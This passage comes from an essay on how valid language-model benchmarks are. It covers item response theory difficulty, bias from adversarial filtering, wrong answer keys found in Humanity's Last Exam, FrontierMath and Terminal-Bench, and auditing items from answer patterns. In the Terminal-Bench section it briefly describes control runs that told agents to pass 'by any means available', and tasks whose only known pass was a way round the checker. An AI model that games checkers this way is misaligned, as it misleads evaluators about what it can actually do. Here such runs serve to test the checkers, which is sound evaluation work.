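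Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, argue that an item's difficulty should depend on both its failure rate and how capable the failing models are. This matters most when different models take different items. Suppose half of a group of weak models with ability $\theta = 0$ pass item A, and half of a group of strong models with $\theta = 2$ pass item B. The failure rates are equal, but the difficulty $b$ is 0 for A and 2 for B. The analyst can put the two groups on one scale only if they have some other items in common. If every model attempts every item equally often, the simple formula ranks the items in the same order as their failure rates, and the main gain is a scale with meaningful distances.

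Two additions make the formula more realistic:

$$P(\text{pass}) = c + (1 - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the item's *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates stronger from weaker models, and $c$ is the lowest chance of passing, which comes from guessing and is about 0.25 for a multiple-choice question with four options. The table shows how each addition changes the chances of passing an item with $b = 3$.

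| Ability $\theta$ | Simple formula | Discrimination of 2, no guessing | Discrimination of 1, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.2% | 29% |
| 2 | 27% | 12% | 45% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 4 | 73% | 88% | 80% |

*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that difficulty becomes hard to interpret when discrimination is close to zero. If a model with $\theta = 0$ passes an item without a guessing floor 27% of the time, the item's discrimination $a$ times its difficulty $b$ must equal 1. A discrimination of 0.5 then gives a difficulty of 2, while a discrimination of 0.05 gives a difficulty of 20, although the model passes equally often in both cases. A model with $\theta = 2$ would pass the second item only about 29% of the time. That item has a huge $b$ because it barely separates models, and a benchmark maker who picked the items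 with the highest $b$ would select many like it.

In the same study, college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics had the lowest average discrimination of the subjects in MMLU, the older test that MMLU-Pro was built from. One would expect reasoning to matter most in these subjects. The result applies only to the models in that study, though, and the same questions might distinguish more clearly between stronger models.

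### What a fitted difficulty can't show

The program that fits $b$ never uses the text of the items. Suppose six models attempt a Petri net puzzle, a question about a rare mineral and a question about a blurred photograph, and only the two strongest models pass each one. All three items then get the same difficulty and discrimination, whether the other models failed for lack of reasoning, for lack of a fact or because they misread an image.

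Fitted difficulty can still track how much work an item takes. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, the average number of tokens per item rose roughly exponentially with $b$ for almost every model. This is some evidence against pure noise or missing trivia as the main source of difficulty, since a model that simply lacks a fact has less reason to write at length. But a model also writes a lot when an item is long and tedious, or when its reasoning repeats without making progress.

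The value of $b$ also depends on which models took the test. *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, fitted difficulties to the results of 35 models, then again using only the 11 from the Qwen family. The Qwen-only difficulties correlated poorly with the models' accuracy and with human ratings.

The ADeLe Team makes a related objection to the Epoch Capability Index, which applies item response theory to many models and benchmarks at once. Its scale can shift whenever new models and benchmarks are added. The team also notes that an ability nearly all models in a pool share can't explain the differences between them. If all the models reasoned equally well, the fitted difficulties would reflect only other things, such as knowledge or visual perception, even if every item required a great deal of reasoning. Zhou and colleagues designed their scales partly to avoid this, since a model's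 ability on them doesn't depend on how other models perform.

### Items that no model passes

An item that every model fails could be extremely hard or impossible. An item is *feasible* if a correct solution exists, the test-taker can reach it, and the checker accepts it. An item with a wrong answer key is infeasible because the checker will reject the right answer.

Failures alone can't show whether an item is very hard or impossible. Suppose the best models in the pool have ability $\theta = 2$. If an item's difficulty is 6, each attempt succeeds about 1.8% of the time, so five attempts all fail about 91% of the time. If the difficulty is 10, all five fail more than 99% of the time, and if the item is impossible, they always fail. Five failures are therefore almost equally likely in all three cases.

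When every attempt fails, more attempts only raise the lower bound on an item's difficulty. After 100 failures, a difficulty of 6 looks unlikely, because an item that hard would have produced at least one pass about 84% of the time. A difficulty of 10 would still produce 100 straight failures about 97% of the time. The likelihood of seeing only failures keeps rising as $b$ grows, so the best-fitting difficulty for an item that no model passes is infinite. When software reports a finite number, it usually comes from the analyst's prior assumptions about how hard items tend to be.

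One sound solution that the checker accepts is much better evidence of whether an item can be solved than any number of failures. The solution can come from a person, a stronger model or the program that generated the item. Without such solutions, a benchmark maker who keeps only the items that all models fail will collect impossible items along with the hard ones.

### What adversarial filtering does to sound items

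Adversarial filtering distorts a benchmark even if every item in the original pool is sound, partly because some items survive by luck. Suppose each of five models solves an item 30% of the time, and the maker gives each model one try and keeps the item only if all five fail. If the tries are independent, the item has a $0.7^5$, or about 17%, chance of surviving. On a later run, each model still solves it 30% of the time.

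Suppose the pool holds 1,000 such items and another 100 that none of the five models can solve. The filter keeps about 168 of the first group and all 100 of the second. The five models scored zero on these items during filtering, but they would score about 19% on a second run. Anyone who used the zero as a baseline would mistake this for progress, even though the models had not changed. Trying each item several times during filtering fixes most of the problem. With four tries per model, an item of the first kind would be kept less than once in a thousand times.

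A second effect of filtering, which more tries don't remove, is that the surviving items overrepresent whatever the filter model is bad at. Suppose a pool contains 500 logic items and 500 items about reading tables, and the filter model reliably solves 80% of the logic items and 20% of the table items. Removing the items it solves leaves 100 logic items and 400 table items. The filter model and a model with the opposite strengths would both score 50% on the original pool. On the filtered test, the filter model scores zero, while the other model scores 68% if its successes within each type are unrelated to the filter model's. Even if the filtered test were called a reasoning benchmark, it would mostly measure how well models read tables.

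Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, explains why taking part in a filter can only lower a model's score on the answers used for filtering. Suppose a panel of four models votes, and the benchmark's maker keeps an item if fewer than two of them solve it. Model A's vote changes the outcome only when exactly one of the other three solves the item, in which case the item is kept if A fails it and removed if A solves it. A's vote therefore never saves an item that A solved or removes one that A failed.

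The penalty is smaller when the panel is larger. Li simulated panels using stored results from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. With eight models on the panel, a member scored 4.07 percentage points lower than it would have if an outside model had voted in its place. With 96 models, the penalty was 0.39 points. On MMLU, under the filtering rule that the makers of MMLU-Pro used, the penalty with eight models was 6.48 points.

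Li also scored the panel members on the same programming tasks with differently worded prompts, using answers that had played no part in the vote. The penalty fell to about a third of its original size. This suggests that most of it came from luck or the wording of the prompt, and the rest from real weaknesses in the models. This split is rough because Li had only one stored run for each model and prompt format.

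Models from the same family as panel members can also score lower. On BigCodeBench, these models scored about 0.66 points lower when four of the eight panel members came from their family than when the panel was more mixed.

MMLU-Pro filtered older MMLU questions with eight models, half of them from the Llama 2 line. On the remaining questions, Li found 36 pairs of models whose order clearly reversed, and in every pair the model that fell behind descended from Llama 2. People also reviewed the questions after the filtering, so the filter may not have caused all of the reversals. Li found no clear reversals among the filter models and models that didn't descend from them. The bias therefore seems minor in comparisons between two models unrelated to the filter models. It matters more in comparisons between a filter model or its relatives and other models.

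### The dispute over adversarial tests

Before chatbots became popular, Samuel Bowman and George Dahl criticised the trend towards building language tests from examples that current models get wrong. In *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), they argued that this guarantees low scores but obscures the abilities the tests should measure.

Phang and colleagues tested the method in 2021 by filtering sets of inference and reading questions against one model at a time. Li reports that the filtered sets were harder for every model, and that stronger filter models made them harder still. But the models' ranking depended on the filter, and a model ranked lower when the filter was the base model it was trained from. Phang and colleagues suggested that scores had moved closer to chance, which could explain some of the ranking changes even if the filter wasn't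 unfair to particular models.

The main argument for filtering is that it removes items with easy shortcuts. For example, a filter model that had learned the triangle shortcut in BIG-Bench Hard would answer the items that contain it correctly, and the filter would then remove them. Some filters target shortcuts more directly, such as by replacing wrong answer options that a model can easily detect.

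This defence is sound for some filters, but it doesn't justify discarding every item a capable model gets right. A model can answer an item correctly through a shortcut or good reasoning, and the filter removes the item either way. The defence is much stronger when the filter model can't solve the item as intended. For example, if a model sees only the answer options and still picks the right one more often than chance, the options contain clues to the answer.

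A recent benchmark uses both kinds of filter. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) describes a generator of questions for agents that can browse the web and run code. In one question, the agent has to identify Mount Fuji from clues, look up the data it needs and calculate the atmospheric pressure. In the first stage of filtering, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answers without any tools, and the filter drops questions that it gets right too often, since a model can answer them without doing the research. In the second stage, the model has a browser and other tools, and the filter drops the questions that it can still solve, which removes questions for being solvable in the intended way.

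Lee and colleagues checked how much the choice of filter model mattered by filtering the same questions again with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The gpt-oss filter had kept 113 questions. The weaker Llama filter kept 193, including 89 (79%) of those 113. Because of this overlap, they describe the filter model as a "calibration hyperparameter", a setting that determines how hard the test is.

The numbers support this only in part. If Llama were simply a weaker filter, the shared questions would make up only part of the Llama set but nearly all of the smaller gpt-oss set. The 89 shared questions do make up less than half of the Llama set, but 24 of the 113 questions in the gpt-oss set are not shared. Some of those 24 may have survived the gpt-oss filter by luck, and others because of particular weaknesses of gpt-oss. Running that filter twice would help to separate the two explanations, because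 any difference between the runs would be due to chance. Lee and colleagues also report that the answer keys for all 89 shared questions matched, but a program had computed those keys before any filtering, so they could hardly have differed.

Their analysis of the failures explains more about why the benchmark is hard. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the six models tested, identified the right person, place or thing 86% of the time but gave the right final answer only 20% of the time. Across the six models, 39% to 64% of failures came from wrong values for properties the models had to look up, and at most 20% came from errors in the calculation itself. A low score on this benchmark therefore mostly reflects trouble finding exact figures, which nobody could have learned from the filter or a fitted difficulty.

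### The case for publishing item-level results

Most of these checks need *item-level data*, a record of how each model did on each item. Benchmark makers produce this record whenever they run a test, but they often publish only the averages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should routinely release the items, test conditions, answers and scores. To show that this can be done, the paper presents OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

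One simple use is to find items that sort models badly. The researchers correlated the models' results on each MMLU item with their total scores on all the other items. For one item the correlation was 0.84, so models that did well on the rest of the test usually passed it. For two others it was near zero or negative, and strong models did worse on them than weak ones. Such items are worth checking, although they aren't necessarily faulty.

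Item-level data can also show that a benchmark measures something unintended. A set of 1,000 items from the bAbI benchmark tests basic deduction with short stories about animals. In a typical item, wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, so Emily is afraid of mice. When researchers grouped the items by which models tended to pass them, items with the same correct answer, such as "wolf", mostly fell into the same group. Some models apparently had a habit of naming certain animals, perhaps because wolves are a common thing to fear, and this habit affected their scores on a test of logic in a way that a single average would not have shown.

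The same kind of analysis gave more encouraging results for MMLU-Pro, which was meant to require more reasoning than MMLU. The main differences between models seemed to depend more on the type of thinking a question required than on its subject. Models that did well on questions involving formal, multi-step calculation also tended to do well on GPQA and on olympiad mathematics problems, while performance on recall questions was only weakly related to either. This is the sort of pattern Cronbach and Meehl wanted test makers to look for, although the labels for the types of thinking are tentative because GPT-5 suggested them and people then revised them.

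For a gated benchmark, the filter models' results on each question matter as much as the final results. Nobody outside the team can see these results for the eight models that filtered MMLU-Pro, so Li had to use other runs and could not separate the filter's effect from that of the later human review. Li recommends that makers name the filter models and their families, state the exact filtering rule, keep each model's result on each question, and say whether they score the same answers they used for filtering. The number of tries per model also belongs on this list, because it determines how many questions survive by luck.

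Publishing a benchmark's items has an obvious drawback, which is that they end up in training data. The proposal's answer, that secrecy gives an advantage to whoever holds the data and that open results help outsiders detect contamination, is weak for a new benchmark because a leak can spoil a test before anyone detects it. The maker could instead publish the table of passes and failures immediately, with the questions identified only by number, and release the text when the benchmark is retired. The table is enough to fit difficulties, find items with poor discrimination and measure the penalty on filter models. Finding out why an item is hard usually also requires the question and the models' answers, so the maker could give a few outside reviewers access to them before the benchmark is retired.

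## Broken questions that look like hard ones

An item with a wrong answer key looks the same in a table of results as one that is too hard, so adversarial filtering keeps nearly all of the broken items and discards most of the sound ones.

### How filtering concentrates errors

Suppose experts write 10,000 candidate questions and give 5% of them a wrong answer key, so the pool has 9,500 sound questions and 500 broken ones. The benchmark's maker then discards every question on which the models' answer matches the key. If the models answer 80% of the sound questions correctly, 1,900 of those remain. Models seldom give the same wrong answer as the key. If they do so on 2% of the broken questions, 490 of those remain. Filtering alone has raised the share of broken questions from 5% to about 20%.

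Stronger models make this worse, because they remove more of the sound items and hardly any more of the broken ones. Expert review helps. The last row of the table assumes reviewers catch three quarters of the broken items and never reject a sound one.

| | Models answer 80% of sound items | Models answer 95% of sound items |
|---|---|---|
| Sound items left | 1,900 | 475 |
| Broken items left | 490 | 490 |
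| Broken share before review | 20.5% | 50.8% |
| Broken share after review | 6.1% | 20.5% |

A formula for the odds shows what drives the result. Let $e$ be the share of candidates with a wrong key, $p$ the share of sound items the models answer correctly, $m$ the share of wrong keys they match, and $r$ the share of broken items that reviewers catch:

$$\frac{\text{broken}}{\text{sound}} = \frac{e}{1-e} \times \frac{1-m}{1-p} \times (1-r)$$

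The odds that an item is broken start at 1 to 19. Filtering multiplies them by 4.9 when the models answer 80% of the sound items and by 19.6 when they answer 95%. In the second case, reviewers would have to catch about 95% of the broken items to restore the original error rate. If the models could answer 99% of the sound items, then before review, 84% of the items left after filtering would be broken. A review process that was good enough for one benchmark may therefore be far too weak for its successor, even if the question writers are just as careful.

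According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran twelve current models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older exam-style test. On 69 questions the models shared an answer that contradicted the key, and in 63 of those cases the key was wrong. An adversarial filter that used these models would keep such questions, and a model would be marked correct on about nine in ten of them only if it gave the key's wrong answer.

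### Three audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known test filtered this way. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Experts around the world submitted questions with answers and explanations, and the organisers tried each question on several leading models. A question that needed an exact answer had to stump all of them. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models and went to expert reviewers. The published test has 2,500 questions.

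About 19% of the attempts got past the models. If 5% of all attempts had a wrong answer key, and the models matched 2% of those keys, then about 3,400 of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers, or 26%, were broken. The 5% is a guess, though not a pessimistic one for questions at the edge of expert knowledge. The reviewers could easily miss these errors. They spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

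*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit by FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. FutureHouse had one of its agents and independent experts compare the official answers to the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with published research. The literature directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. For the other 20%, the verdict depended on interpretation. FutureHouse's own figure for contradicted answers was 29%, give or take 3.7 percentage points, and it blamed these answers on the incentive to write questions that models fail.

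The organisers then ran their own checks and found an error rate of 18%. That is well outside FutureHouse's margin of error, so the two groups probably applied different standards. A fifth of the answers were open to interpretation, so a somewhat stricter or more lenient reviewer could easily change the error rate by ten percentage points. An answer that conflicts with the literature also isn't necessarily wrong, since the question may concern a real exception to what most papers report.

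In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions on the test. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several models made eight attempts at each question, and internal experts decided which questions to accept unchanged. They accepted 668. Two separate groups of experts then proposed repairs for the faulty questions, models suggested others, and internal experts chose or combined the proposals. This produced 1,143 repaired questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain.

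Zhai and colleagues accepted a question only when they had positive evidence that it was sound, so their results don't show that 73% of Humanity's Last Exam is broken. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so questions from other subjects often ended up in the uncertain group. Many of the repairs concern only the explanation, which nobody uses to score models. Among the questions that failed the first stage, invalid explanations outnumbered valid ones, but most of the question texts were fine.

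The scores give a better idea of how many faults mattered. The table shows percentage accuracy on the text-only questions. "Repaired" means that the team changed the question or the answer, not just the explanation.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
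| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points over the whole set and 38 points on the repaired questions. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the repaired ones make up about 26% (10/38) of the set. The same calculation for the other six models gives between 24% and 29%. So roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that could affect the score, not counting any faults among the uncertain ones. That share is much closer to the first two audits' findings than the raw count of 1,143 repairs suggests.

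Every model also did better on the repaired questions than on the corrected test as a whole. Grok 4.1 Fast, the weakest of the seven, scored 43% on the repaired questions and 29% overall. This would be expected if the filter had let in fairly ordinary questions because their answer keys were wrong. In one example, a patient had a complete palsy of the nerve that drives most eye movements. The key located the damage in the reticular formation, but the nerve's nucleus is in the midbrain. A model that correctly answered "midbrain" would have been marked wrong, and the filter would have counted the question as too hard for it.

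Two other factors may help explain the high scores on repaired questions. Models helped propose the repairs, so some of the new answers may lean towards what models tend to say. The corrected test also still contains the uncertain questions, some of which are probably broken and lower the overall scores. Neither factor seems likely to account for all of the 14-point difference for Grok, but the repaired scores are best read as approximate.

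The faults also made the models look more overconfident than they were, because some correct answers given with confidence were marked wrong. The standard scoring procedure compares each model's stated confidence with its accuracy. Correcting the faulty questions reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error on them from 63 to 28.

The kind of fault varied by subject. Among the faulty answers that the team repaired, 97% in biology and medicine were incorrect, whereas in chemistry a larger share were incomplete, vague or badly formatted. In physics, engineering and the humanities, the reviewers mostly could not decide whether an answer was right. A single error rate for the whole test hides these differences, and comparisons between models on the physics questions are much less reliable than the overall numbers suggest.

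### FrontierMath and the shortage of people who can check it

Second reviews of some FrontierMath problems suggested that about one in 20 had an error, more than most people expected. Filtering out problems that models could solve seems not to have been the cause. When Epoch AI introduced the benchmark, it said that mathematicians wrote the problems and other mathematicians reviewed them, and it described no such filtering.

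In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had found apparently fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of these findings were right. After a human review, Epoch released a second version in June that corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 more, 42% in total. The research-level problems in Tier 4 were no more likely to be corrected or removed than the rest (38% against 43%), but Epoch removed 7 of those 50 and only 5 of the other 300, possibly because the errors in the hardest problems were harder to fix.

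The early estimate was poor, most likely because very few people can check these problems. To confirm an answer, a reviewer has to repeat much of the author's work, which can take days. A reviewer who works faster will find an obvious gap in the argument but may miss a dropped condition or an arithmetic slip. Even publishing a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it carefully. The first public sample problem contained a formula that made no sense as printed, and apparently nobody told its author until one reader looked closely.

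Models couldn't help at first either, because the leading ones solved less than 2% of the problems. A correct answer that the checker rejected would have been hard to spot among thousands of wrong ones. By the time Epoch ran its AI-assisted review, models were solving a large share of the problems, so a model's disagreement with the answer key was evidence that the key might be wrong. Gated benchmarks are generally hardest to check when they are new, which is also when their low scores get the most attention.

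The errors change what the old scores mean. Before the corrections, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. If a third of the problems were impossible to pass, the highest possible score was about 67%, and a score of 50% meant the model had solved three quarters of the valid problems. Three quarters is an upper estimate, since a model can sometimes match the answer key on a faulty problem.

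An earlier correction shows how single problems can shift a ranking. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, staff found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One had a faulty grader, and after regrading, only four versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Pro had the right answer. The other had a faulty statement, so Epoch corrected it and reran every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Each problem was worth about two percentage points, so fixing both could add four points to GPT-5.2 Pro's score and nothing to most competitors' scores.

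Epoch also found a mistake in the statement of a public sample problem. Several models correctly answered the problem as written but were marked wrong, because the answer key was for the problem the author had meant to write.

A benchmark can avoid wrong answer keys by using problems that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and four other models solved none. Someone still has to translate each conjecture into Lean accurately, and a failure on an open problem doesn't show how far the problem is beyond the model's ability.

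### The Terminal-Bench tasks that no agent solved

Terminal-Bench tests AI agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer. These tasks can be broken in more ways than a written question can. The instructions may leave something out, the software may not start, or the checking program may reject a correct result or accept a wrong one.

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski et al., 2026) examines the production records of the benchmark's third version. The records cover 639 tasks and 28,801 trial runs, and include reviewers' discussions as well as scores. For 125 tasks, no agent passed in an ordinary run. The records also include three kinds of control run. The first tested the task author's reference solution with the checker. The second gave the checker an empty solution, which it should reject. In the third, the researchers told an agent to pass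 by any means available, to see what the checker would accept.

The team then applied a series of tests to each of the 125 tasks, stopping at the first one that fitted:

1. If the author's reference solution failed, the task was broken (14 tasks).
2. If technical breakdowns caused at least half of the agents' failures, the zero said little about the agents (8 tasks).
3. If there was firm evidence that a way round the checker was the only known route to a pass, the task was unsuitable (4 tasks).
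4. If the reference solution had run at least once and had passed every time, the task counted as a certified unsolved candidate (78 tasks).
5. If none of these applied, nobody could say whether the task was solvable (21 tasks).

Two of the tasks appear on a leaderboard as 0%. Agents failed one in all 33 trials, typically after producing about 275,000 tokens, even though the reference solution worked. In the other, all 18 attempts ended in a technical breakdown before the agent had done any real work.

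The number of certified tasks depends on how much evidence certification requires. Of the 125 tasks, 85 had a reference solution that passed at least once. Excluding tasks where technical breakdowns dominated leaves 79, and excluding those with firm evidence of a way round the checker leaves 78. If the reference solution must also have run at least twice, only 25 remain. A single successful run doesn't show that the checker would accept a different correct solution, or the same one on another run.

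The records show a definite fault in 26 of the 125 tasks (21%) and leave another 17% undecided. These numbers seem reasonably solid, since moving the cut-off for technical breakdowns changed the label of only one to three tasks. The judgments about individual runs were less reliable, as a panel of automatic judges agreed with human labels in 41 of 53 disputed cases. Even a certified task may not test what its author intended, because an agent can run out of time installing software before it reaches the difficult part.

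The rejected proposals show how faulty tasks get into such a benchmark in the first place. Contributors had submitted 555 tasks that the maintainers never accepted. Too little difficulty was the most common reason, but many proposals had vague instructions, unreliable environments or bad checkers. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues compared how often agents passed the rejected tasks:

| Main reason for rejection | Average pass rate |
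|---|---|
| Too easy | 64% |
| Quality or labelling problems | 45% |
| Checker too easy to get round | 41% |
| Broken or unpredictable environment | 18% |
| Vague or incomplete instructions | 17% |
| Checker too narrow, or task too hard | 10% |

A benchmark maker who kept only the tasks with pass rates below 20% would keep most of the vague and broken ones. Pass rates also don't help identify weak checkers, which let some agents through and can make a task look easier than it is. The categories are rough because one AI judge assigned each proposal a single main reason after reading the discussion.

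Among tasks that work, a low pass rate is some evidence of difficulty. For 346 tasks that at least one agent had solved, the shortest successful run used a median of about 25,000 tokens when passes were rare and about 12,000 when they were common. Tasks that few agents pass thus tend to need more work, which would be surprising if most of them were hard only because of random faults.

None of this shows why agents fail the certified tasks. To find out, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose an experiment with hints, which they have not yet run. They would write the hints in advance, from slight to substantial, and give them to the same model in repeated trials, keeping the task, software, checker, budget and number of retries fixed. If a small hint reliably turned failure into success, the agent had probably been missing some context. If the agent succeeded only with a lot of guidance, the task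 would seem more genuinely difficult.

That is a good design, but the length of a hint is a poor guide to what the agent lacked. Suppose an agent must repair a damaged database. A hint about which of two file formats the checker expects supplies something the instructions should have included. A hint to rebuild the index before the tables might be just as short, yet it could give away the whole insight the task was meant to test. The researchers would need to sort the hints beforehand into facts that a competent person would have had to ask for and ideas they should have worked out.

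Lue Chee Lip and colleagues want benchmark makers to publish evidence for each unsolved task, including whether the reference solution passes, whether an empty solution fails, and whether the agents reached the difficult part. Outsiders have started to examine such evidence too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced a series of reviews in which Epoch AI marks each benchmark as verified, flawed or lacking enough information to judge.

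### Whether rankings survive correction

A common argument is that errors hurt every model equally, so the ranking is still right. This is true if every model fails every broken item. Suppose 20% of a test is broken and two models score 60% and 50% on the sound items. They score 48% and 40% on the whole test, so the order stays the same and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.

Humanity's Last Exam partly supports the reply. The seven models in the audit by Zhai and colleagues ranked in the same order before and after correction, except that correction broke one tie. Someone who only wanted to know which model was best would have got the same answer from the faulty version.

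However, correcting the broken questions reduced Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7.1 points to 4.9. The gaps would have widened, as the reply predicts, if the broken questions had lowered every model's score by the same proportion. On the repaired questions alone, Claude Opus 4.6 led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 12 points before the repairs and by less than 3 afterwards, while GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

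So the faulty questions separated the models more sharply than the corrected versions did. Perhaps the stronger models were better at guessing what a badly worded question meant. Some models may also have seen the published answers, including the wrong ones. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, but neither guessing the intended meaning nor recalling answers is what people have in mind when they cite the test as a measure of reasoning.

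FrontierMath's January corrections went the other way and mainly helped models already near the top. Stanford HAI warns that flawed items can also promote weak models over better ones. The direction of the effect depends on the faults, so nobody can work it out without finding them. It seems reasonable to trust a ranking on a moderately faulty test when the models' scores are far apart. The sizes of the gaps deserve less trust, and so do claims about what no model can do, because those claims rest on the items most likely to be broken.

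### Finding bad items from the pattern of answers

Checking every item by hand is expensive, and item response theory offers a way to decide where to look first. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, add a ceiling, $d$, to the usual formula:

$$P(\text{pass}) = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

As before, $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the item's difficulty, $a$ its discrimination and $c$ the chance of passing by guessing. The ceiling $d$ is the chance that an extremely able model passes.

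On a sound question with four options, weak models guess and pass about 25% of the time, while strong models approach 100%. If the answer key is wrong, weak models still match it about 25% of the time, but strong models choose the right answer and so rarely match it, which means the pass rate falls as ability rises. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with $d = 1$, which forces the curve to rise towards certain success, and once with $d = 0$, which forces it to fall towards certain failure. An item is suspect if the falling curve fits better.

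For example, suppose three of ten weak models pass an item and none of ten strong ones do. A pass rate that falls from 30% for weak models to almost zero for strong ones makes this result about ten times as probable as a constant rate of 15% does, and no rising pass rate makes it more probable than the constant rate does. Counting failures alone would miss this pattern, because a hard item that only the strongest models pass could also produce 17 failures out of 20.

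Land and Bikel applied the method to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. It marked 874 items as suspect, and 81% of these had a wrong answer key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the unmarked items. Among the 200 most suspect items, 95% had wrong keys. Most of the signal comes from disagreement between the key and the best models. When items were ranked only by how many of the ten strongest models answered differently from the key, 91.5% of the top 200 had wrong keys.

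Those success rates depend on another AI model, GPT-5.4, which read the judgments of several strong models and then decided which answer keys were wrong, because nobody could review 20,000 items by hand. If strong models share a mistaken belief, both the method and GPT-5.4 will probably repeat it. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of suspect items, but that doesn't rule out errors that many models share.

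The items the method found were often broken for mundane reasons. Some benchmarks had copied an error from an older dataset. Others labelled answers by a mechanical rule. In one test of whether models can pick the better of two replies, the reply marked as better is a guide to Japanese business etiquette that claims women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

Wrong answer keys can help detect contamination, because a model is unlikely to agree with them unless it has seen them. One small model that rates other models' answers agreed with 78% of the suspect keys on preference tests, against 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel treat this as a reason to check the model's training data. It doesn't prove contamination, since the model may have learned the same bad rule that produced the keys.

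The method needs some models to pass an item and some to fail it, so it can't fit a curve to items that every model misses, which are the ones that matter most for a gated benchmark. Land and Bikel set such items aside and treat unanimous disagreement with the key as a warning sign. The method also can't distinguish a wrong key from a trick question. On a good adversarial question, weak models might guess at random while strong ones all choose the same plausible wrong answer, so the pass rate would fall with ability even though the key is right.

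Wrong answer keys are also harder to detect in questions without answer options. When the answer is a number or a formula, weak models can't match a wrong key by guessing, so they score near zero along with the strong models, and accuracy doesn't fall as models get stronger. Many questions in Humanity's Last Exam are of this kind. Public data on that test are also limited. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists results for 19 models on 1,792 questions, but only 39% of the table is filled in, or about seven results per question. In Land and Bikel's tests, the method still worked well with half of their 114 models, then gradually got worse as they removed more. For Humanity's Last Exam, experts with time to work through the questions are still the better way to find the broken ones.

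## Sound questions that are hard for a side reason

A benchmark can have a correct answer for every item and still be hard for the wrong reason. Suppose a model has to read a logic puzzle from a photograph and answer in a strict format. It can fail because it misreads the photograph, or because it works out the right answer but leaves out a bracket. A side requirement like this, separate from what the benchmark is meant to measure, is called a *task demand*. Task demands are a common source of spurious difficulty, and they matter especially for gated benchmarks because weak models often seem to handle them worse than strong models do.

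### Competence and performance in children

The idea comes from research on young children. Developmental psychologists distinguish *competence*, the ability a child has, from *performance*, what the child does on a particular test. A child may have an ability but fail to show it because the test also requires memory, attention or the self-control to resist a tempting answer.

Researchers have long disputed when children begin to understand that other people can hold false beliefs. In the classic test, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and somebody moves it. The child has to say where the character will look for it. Until about the age of four, children do worse than chance because they tend to choose where the object is now.

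Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016), in *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task*, suspected that younger children understand more than the traditional false-belief task reveals. A child who knows where the object is must suppress that answer, and must also interpret the question and produce a response. *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds’ Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* describes how Setoh and colleagues reduced both demands. In their story, Emma puts an apple in one of two containers, and her brother takes it somewhere unknown while she is away, so the child has no current location to suppress. Two practice questions let the children get used to answering "where" questions by pointing at one of two pictures.

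With these changes, children of two and a half did better than chance. They failed again when Setoh and colleagues made the practice less effective or used a story with a stronger temptation. Restoring the demand strengthens the case by showing that the demand made the difference.

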